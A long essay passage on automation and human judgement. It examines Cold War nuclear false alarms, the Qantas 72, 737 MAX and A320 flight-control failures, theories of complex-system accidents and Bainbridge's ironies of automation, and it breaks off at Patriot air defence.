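On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack because its computers were displaying a simulation written for testing. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded a report on the incident from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter.

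NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and correctly began the alert procedures. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute because they also received data directly from the sensors. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had registered no launches. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

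Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

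Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, tells the best-known story about these alarms in his memoirs, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom told him that the other warning systems showed no launches.

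Gates places these calls in November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places them in June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the calls better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The story reached print second-hand. If it is accurate, it does not show that Brzezinski held back because of his own stake in the outcome. He expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, did not wake his wife, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He waited for confirmation, which never came because the sensors had detected nothing.

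Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software was already running on NORAD's computers when it somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Nobody had a complete record of the starting state, the practical difficulty that Ladkin and colleagues describe.

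Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had removed the possibility of a repeat. The air force then spent 16 million dollars on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Before the test site was ready, a related mistake occurred at a new radar site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a test there in March 1980, with a NORAD general present. The system matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD called a missile display conference.

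### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed an attack from submarines.

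NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A chip in the equipment that assembled these messages failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos in messages to different command posts. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the twos.

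Hart and Goldwater interviewed air force personnel, who had three reasons for doubt: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. All three depend on knowing how the system works and what an attack should look like.

Not all the human procedures ran smoothly. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off as part of the alert, and it took off even after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. An organisation, like a program, can continue a prepared sequence after the reason for it has gone.

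To find the fault, NORAD ran the system again in the same configuration. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June it produced another false attack warning, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that the response did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

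This was an error of functioning in Turing's sense, caused by a broken part, but the design of the message let the fault look like an attack. NORAD then replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages, added a check on everything it sent, and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

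Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole, including its staff, had worked properly. They also asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that came while they were receiving erroneous data. Staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

GAO considered the November and June failures preventable, but it did not think every false alarm could be prevented. In March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. GAO expected such mistakes to recur because no system can cover every exception. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO's 1985 testimony to Congress, reported that NORAD had addressed its problems but that false events had not stopped.

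### Sunlight and Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Its satellites viewed the American missile fields at a low angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

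Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He told them that the system had malfunctioned. He had no missiles to launch, although Mind Matters credits him with saving the world by not launching the retaliatory strike. Nobody knows whether a war would have followed if he had passed the alarm on, because his superiors might also have doubted it.

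In interviews with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999 and with the BBC in 2013, Petrov explained his decision mostly by what he knew. He had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, and he told Hoffman that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. The alarm had passed through nearly thirty levels of checking, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them so quickly. Operators watching the satellites' pictures told him they saw no missile. Ground radars also detected nothing, but missiles would have come within their range only later, so this mainly confirmed a judgement he had already made.

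It is harder to connect his decision with what he had to lose. Passing the alarm on would have been safer for his career. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him for it, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. Fear for his life did not favour either answer, since he could expect to die in a real attack or in a war that began by mistake. That fear gave him a strong reason to judge the alarm correctly but did not help him do so.

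One part of Petrov's account supports the idea that having something at stake restrains people. He said that he was never sure, and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. At even odds the evidence alone can't settle the decision, so a person has to consider which mistake would be worse. Petrov told Hoffman that he had not wanted to make a mistake, which may reflect conscience, professional pride or dread of a nuclear war. He was speaking 16 and 30 years after the event, when he was famous for it, and nobody can now separate these motives.

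Petrov also credited his training. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, another officer with the same things to lose might have reported an attack.

### People who brought weapons closer to use

During the Cuban missile crisis, the danger on one submarine came from human judgement. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew had no contact with Moscow and were working in temperatures above 45 degrees Celsius.

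Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, calmed him down, and B-59 surfaced. Another submarine commander from the same mission doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In Arkhipov's account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and Savitsky took this for an attack.

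No computer misled anyone on B-59. Savitsky, the captain, and Arkhipov were both aboard and both stood to die. In Orlov's version, Savitsky expected to die and wanted to sink the American ships first. The risk to his own life did not restrain him in that account, because he believed he had little left to protect by waiting.

People can also mistake an exercise for preparations for war, much as NORAD's computers reported a simulation as an attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. A report by a US presidential advisory board, quoted in The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, found unprecedented military activity in the Warsaw Pact during the exercise. The board thought Soviet commanders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Their concern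 rested partly on reports from intelligence officers abroad, whom Moscow had told to look for signs of an attack.

### Why the record gives no success rate

All four false alarms ended without war, but four cases are too few to show that human judgement is reliable. If people stop each serious false alarm with probability q, and the alarms are independent, the chance that they stop all n alarms is qⁿ. With q at one half and n at 4, that is 1 in 16. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, four successes rule out only success rates below about 47 per cent. A longer list of alarms would narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only if the cases were equally serious and the list left nothing out.

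There is also a selection problem. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. Let s be the chance that, after such a war, somebody is left who compiles the record. Then the chance that a person who compiles the record finds no failures in it is

qⁿ / ( qⁿ + s · (1 − qⁿ) ).

If s is 1, the chance of a clean record is qⁿ, and the record counts as evidence in the ordinary way. If s is 0, a clean record is certain for any q above zero, however bad people are at stopping alarms. A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, so s probably lies between 0 and 1. With q at one half, n at 4 and s at one tenth, the chance of a clean record is 40 per cent, compared with 6 per cent using qⁿ alone. Some philosophers object that survival is more likely if q is high, and so should count as evidence for a high q. Even on their view, a handful of cases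 is too few to determine q.

Poor records and secrecy make the count even less reliable. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. The National Security Archive revealed only in 2012 that another false alert had occurred on 28 May 1980.

There is also no machine's record for comparison, because neither superpower is known to have let a warning computer launch missiles by itself. A computer that launched at the first warning would have started a war in each of the four cases. One that required both satellites and radars to report an attack would not have launched in 1979 or 1980. In those two years, the people on duty acted mostly for reasons that an engineer could have written down as rules, but they were able to act on them before anyone had written the rules.

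### Perrow and Sagan on complex organisations

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their staff try to prevent them. He considered such accidents likely in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that its operators neither expect nor quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so fast, or in so fixed an order, that there is little room to correct a mistake. Several small failures can then combine into an accident that nobody planned for.

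Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, searched military archives for nuclear close calls and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One took place on 28 October 1962, the day after the B-59 incident, when radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Either event alone would probably not have caused a false alarm.

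Sagan compared Perrow's theory with a more hopeful one, that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they have enough backup equipment, training and commitment to safety. He found that backups can create new dangers. SAC kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near the Thule radar station, partly so that its crew could report whether the station still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from Thule Air Base. If it had destroyed the station, the loss of contact could have looked like the start of an attack.

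Backups also worked as intended. Brown told Carter that separate paths from the sensors had provided the basis for the right decision in 1979. Those paths helped because satellites and radars rely on different physical effects and do not usually produce the same error. The NORAD computer had no such independence, so when it went wrong, several command posts received the same false attack warning at once, which is a common-mode failure.

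Sagan also criticised defence officials for failing to learn from the false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary, they blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape and did not ask why the design had let so small an error spread so far. He warned that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more hostile. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

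An alert on one side could also trigger an alert on the other. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, a US defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Wiener's worry about speed applies especially here, because each side would have had only minutes to interpret the other's reaction.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because its supporters can explain a long period without disaster by saying that the accident has not happened yet. It is also little help in predicting how often accidents will happen. GAO's finding that the failures of 1979 and June 1980 were preventable is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, and NORAD's fixes seem to have dealt with the causes of those failures. But Perrow would have expected the continued false events that GAO reported in 1985.

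### Commitments to human control

During the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an American strike killed its leaders before they could respond. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. The design kept people in the launch sequence, but the National Security Archive notes that it may have minimised the human safeguards on which the United States relied.

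Several governments have since promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later the US defence act for 2025 stated that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

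These are policy statements that provide for no inspections, and Russia is not a party to any of them. The 2022 declaration covers the information a leader uses to decide, while the statement from Lima mentions only the decision.

The difference matters because all four false alarms were errors in the information supplied for a decision. Even if the superpowers had automated the jobs of Petrov and the duty officers at NORAD, a person would still have made the final decision in every case, so both countries would have complied with the Lima wording. By Gates's account, a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, which is little time to discover that a warning system has mistaken the moon for a missile.

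## Flight computers that acted on false readings

In the nuclear false alarms, computers reported an attack and people decided how to respond. On many modern airliners, flight computers can also act on their own. The pilot's sidestick sends them electrical signals, and they move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. They can also move those surfaces without the pilot's input if their readings indicate danger. If the readings are false, the computers can put a working aircraft into a dive before anyone on board has time to question them.

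The most important reading here is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the air flowing towards it. A small vane on the side of the nose swings into line with the airflow, and a sensor measures its position. Raising the angle increases the wing's lift until the air no longer follows the upper surface. The wing then loses much of its lift, which pilots call a stall. Lowering the nose corrects a stall, so a computer that receives a falsely high angle will push the nose down.

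### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew, at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The aircraft had three air data units, which process the sensors' readings and pass them to the flight computers. At 12:40 local time, one of these units began to produce false values, and two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded. The figures on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

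After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the aircraft suddenly pitched down two minutes after the first false values, until its nose was 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then responded normally, but had lost 690 feet by the time it began to climb. Less than three minutes later it dived again, less steeply, and lost 400 feet.

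The first dive threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened. At least 110 passengers and nine of the crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died.

The crew could not find out what was wrong. Fault messages scrolled up the screen faster than the crew could deal with them, and the recommended actions did not prevent the second dive. The crew called engineers in Sydney by satellite telephone, but they could not solve the problem either. Fearing a third dive, the captain flew by hand to the airfield at Learmonth in Western Australia, descended cautiously in wide circles, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. It noted that the captain had moved his sidestick by the right amount, whereas a startled pilot might have pulled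 too hard and thrown people about more violently.

The crew could have prevented both dives by switching off the air data from the faulty unit, but they received no message to do so, and nothing they knew about the aircraft suggested that the fault could affect the flight controls. Airbus issued a new procedure after the accident. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew had instructions for it and switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

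### Why a gap of 1.2 seconds mattered

For most readings, the A330's flight computers used the middle of the three values, so that a single wild value could not affect the result. For the angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 instead, because the middle value could be wrong if the aircraft slipped sideways through the air. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, but sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right, so a sideslip could make them both wrong in the same way.

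A wild value does affect an average, so the program had to filter it out. It compared all three values with their median 25 times a second and applied these rules:

1. If a value differs from the median by more than a set threshold for longer than one second, reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If value 1 or value 2 crosses the threshold even briefly, ignore the current values and use the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
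3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the current average without comparing the values again, and return to normal working.

The designers limited the use of an old figure to 1.2 seconds because they considered that the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on one while manoeuvring.

These rules dealt with nearly every fault. If a sensor stuck at a false value, the computers rejected it after one second, before they needed the fresh figure. A single short spike was over before the 1.2 seconds ended. The filter failed only if one spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers then accepted the second spike as a genuine reading.

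Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulator. The true angle of attack was 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the average was

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 = about 26 degrees.

Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Stall protection moved them 4 degrees, and a function that stops the nose rising at high speed added 6. The total of 10 degrees was close to the most the program could command.

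A higher false reading would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched off the protection against stalling if the average of the two readings had exceeded 30 degrees, leaving only the 6 degrees. With sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, any spike above 57.7 degrees would have pushed the average past that limit.

The laboratory robot in the walled arena was hard to predict because small differences grew exponentially. In the flight computer, a small difference could matter without growing, because the program contained sharp thresholds. A spike that ended a fraction of a second earlier would have had no effect. Such faults are hard to find by testing, because a tester who tries spikes 1.0 and 1.5 seconds apart may see nothing wrong. The same air data unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, setting off false stall warnings for half an hour without changing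 the flight path.

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused the loss of the aircraft, because the program's behaviour was still limited near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the filter would have rejected a faulty unit before then. The function that stops the nose rising worked only above about two-thirds of the speed of sound, much faster than an aircraft flies near the ground.

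### How the flaw got past its designers

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. It had first used the same method as on its smaller A320, with no 1.2-second pause. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, the A330's sister model, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus rewrote the filter to deal with this and added the pause.

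Its safety engineers had considered the danger that later became real, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. In their assessment of the flight control system, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, they found one way false readings could cause such a command, the failure of two air data units at once. They calculated the probability of this as less than one in a billion per flight hour, and believed that the program could handle any fault in a single unit.

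That calculation may well have been correct for the failure it covered, but the failure-rate formula leaves out any input that nobody has thought of. The engineers knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. The manufacturer of the air data units had not identified repeated spikes as a possible fault. The ATSB thought a systematic study of how the filter switched between modes could probably have revealed the flaw. It also acknowledged that nobody could test every pattern of inputs to such a complex system.

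The ATSB reported wide agreement among experts that when software contributes to an accident, the fault is usually in its requirements and the code works as designed. Like the program that misread the moon at Thule, the A330's filter did what its designers specified in a situation their model did not include.

Investigators never found out what started the fault in the air data unit. They established that its processor was mislabelling data, so the unit sent out the value of one quantity under the name of another. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including transmissions from a naval station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip. The unit worked normally again after someone switched it off and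 on.

This kind of fault occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and it caused a dive once in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. European rules allowed a hazardous failure at most once in 10 million hours, so the observed rate met the standard. But because that rate was based on a single event, the true rate could have been as high as one in 5 million hours at the 95 per cent confidence level, twice the permitted maximum. Airbus redesigned the filter anyway, and ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that all of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

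### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in less than five months. The MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft, with larger engines mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack the engines generated extra lift, which made the control column lighter to pull than the regulations allowed. Boeing corrected this with a program called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

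MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and did not compare them. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. A pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again, with no limit on the number of repetitions.

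Boeing's first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and removed the load condition. It did not describe the system in the pilots' manuals.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, soon after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a replacement sensor on the left side was reading 21 degrees too high because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain corrected it each time with the switch, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counter it.

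The crew that had flown the same aircraft the evening before experienced the same fault and survived. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and they cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. But they left important details out of their report, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn what had happened on that flight.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already told pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser motor if this happened, and the crew did so. They then had to bring the stabiliser back by turning a wheel in the cockpit, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored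 the power to use the electric switch, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagree about the Ethiopian crew's role. Ethiopia's 2022 final report blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS had caused the dive, but thought the report should also have said that the crew left the engines at take-off power and used the electric switch too little. The wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed.

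Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unexpected stabiliser movement within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser unexpectedly, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake loudly to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

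The pilots on both flights, whose own lives were at stake, tried to control the aircraft until they crashed. People on the ground had already made the decisive errors. Engineers let MCAS, a powerful system, depend on one sensor, managers left it out of the manuals, and the regulator approved the aircraft without fully understanding how MCAS had changed.

The failure that set off MCAS was also quite foreseeable, because engineers had known for decades that vanes stick, break and get hit by birds. When the MAX returned to service, MCAS compared both sensors and stayed off if they disagreed, acted only once for each high reading, and never moved the stabiliser further than a pilot could counteract with the column. Boeing could have designed it this way from the start. The MAX is therefore better evidence of the danger of bad design than of the limits of prediction.

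### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account comes from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the NTSB's records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigator BEA, adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. BEA thought the drop probably occurred while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves surfaces on the wings and tail, was taking over from another.

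Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A computer's memory stores each number as a row of ones and zeros, using tiny electric charges. A high-energy particle that passes through a chip can turn a zero into a one. For example, if an angle of 2 degrees is stored as 00000010, changing the second digit from the left makes it 01000010, which is 66. The chip is undamaged and the program is unchanged, but the program now works from a false number. This can happen even if the program is deterministic, because the particle changes the machine's state between steps.

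Engineers knew about this risk long before 2025. They can add extra digits to each stored number so that a circuit can detect and reverse a change. The two air data units that failed on Qantas aircraft lacked this protection in their processors, although units made after 2002 had it. The ATSB warned in 2011 that the risk was growing as electronic parts shrank, and that no specific regulation yet required manufacturers to deal with it.

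About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed a fix, according to *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025). For most of them, the fix was to go back to an earlier version of the software. This took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, although some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prohibited affected aircraft from carrying passengers until they were fixed. Airbus announced the problem on a Friday, and by the following Monday fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

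Thousands of aircraft ran the same software and so had the same weakness, which a burst of solar radiation could have triggered in many of them at once, causing a common-mode failure. The shared software also made the repair fast, because one correction worked for every aircraft. An airline that discovers a bad habit in one of its pilots has no comparable way to remove it from the others over a weekend.

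The cause is less certain than the first announcement suggested. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) replaced the emergency order and kept the ban on the affected version. It says that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. It still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and gives no physical reason for the malfunction. The NTSB's preliminary account mentions a concern about the ELAC's software design but does not name radiation as the cause.

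Some passengers are suing JetBlue and Airbus. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they doubt the radiation explanation and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault that occurred when one ELAC took over from another. No investigator has confirmed the allegation. Both explanations could be true if corrupted data in one computer caused the switch to the other.

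### What the crews could do

| Case | Source of the surprise | What the crew could do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Mislabelled data, and a filter whose designers had not considered spikes 1.2 seconds apart | Nothing for about two seconds, then recover by hand | 119 injured, 12 seriously |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A faulty sensor, and a false assumption about how fast pilots would react | Correct each push with the switch, or cut the motor's power early | 346 dead |
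| JetBlue A320, 2025 | Possibly memory corrupted by radiation | Very little, as the autopilot recovered in seconds | 22 slightly injured |

Investigators never explained the Qantas fault and may never fully explain the JetBlue one, but both aircraft recovered within seconds. The MAX crashes had a more ordinary cause, a bad sensor, and killed everyone on board. The outcomes differed because of how long the computer kept acting on the false reading. The Qantas A330's computers pushed the nose down for about two seconds, after which the captain could recover, while MCAS on the MAX could repeat its command until the aircraft hit the ground.

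In all three cases the weakness seems to have come from a change to an earlier design. Airbus rewrote the A330's filter after a test flight, Boeing strengthened MCAS late in its testing, and airlines fixed the problem on the A320 by removing a recent update. An engineer repairing one fault naturally concentrates on it and may not repeat the whole search for others.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

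Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why people who take over from a machine often do badly. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about the operators of factories and power stations as well as pilots. Designers automate a task, she wrote, because they regard the human operator as unreliable. But they leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which usually includes dealing with failures. The operator also has to cope with the designers' own errors.

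She gave several reasons why this arrangement fails. Manual skill declines without practice, so someone who has only watched for years may handle the controls clumsily. People are slow to recall knowledge they rarely use. However motivated they are, they cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. This bears on the claim about human stakes, because it means that fear of the consequences cannot keep a person alert.

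The operator also lacks a picture of the present situation. Bainbridge observed that process operators would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, which makes the task harder than normal and may require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average but is likely to have less.

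The captain of Flight 72 received contradictory warnings for two minutes before the first dive, then had seconds to recover from a movement he had not caused. He recovered well, which shows that sudden takeovers can succeed. The Ethiopian pilots had the right instruction but had to carry it out while an alarm shook the control column and the aircraft gathered speed. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds and overlooked almost all the difficulties that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier.

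In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an A330, over the Atlantic. The computers detected that the readings disagreed and, unlike MCAS, did not act on them. The autopilot disconnected and left the flying to the crew, whose own lives were at stake. One of the pilots mistakenly pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the ocean less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

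Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable automatic systems, which seldom need a person, may require the most spending on training. Airlines train crews in simulators, but crews can rehearse only failures that someone has imagined, so no Qantas crew could have practised for spikes 1.2 seconds apart before October 2008.

### The safety record of automated airliners

Flying has become much safer as computers have taken over more of the work, the opposite of what we would expect if automation were a greater danger than human error. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torres calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

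Airline deaths vary greatly from year to year. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one for every 5.8 million flights. They killed 244 people on board, compared with 72 the year before. In 2025, two accidents alone, a collision over Washington and the crash of an Air India jet at Ahmedabad, killed more than 300 people on the airliners involved.

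Automation explains only part of the long improvement in safety, because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training have improved over the same decades. Airbus told the ATSB that its computer-controlled aircraft have a lower accident rate than earlier generations, but Airbus sells these aircraft, and newer aircraft also benefit from the other improvements. The ATSB also pointed out that nobody had systematically counted the occurrences in which faulty software design affected flight controls. Most of the stalls that automatic protection has prevented also go unrecorded, because those flights land safely.

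The figures also compare pilots who have a lot of automation with pilots who have less. Airliners do not carry passengers without pilots, so the figures don't measure how safe a computer would be alone. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a crew saved an aircraft whose software was acting on a false reading, and pilots deal with many smaller faults that the statistics don't include.

A good average safety record can also hide a dangerous aircraft model. The MAX had been in service for less than two years, with fewer than 400 aircraft, when its second crash led regulators to ground it. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not changed. It relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about four months later.

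## Air-defence shootdowns by machine and by human decision

Air-defence crews have to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, often in a minute or two. They may kill everyone on board if they wrongly judge it hostile, or die themselves if they fail to recognise an attack. Both people and computers have mistaken harmless aircraft for hostile ones, and official inquiries into several cases allow a rough comparison. Machine error and human error can never be fully separated, because people set up the machines and rely on the information they display.

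### The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thought automatic firing suited a nuclear war but not lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

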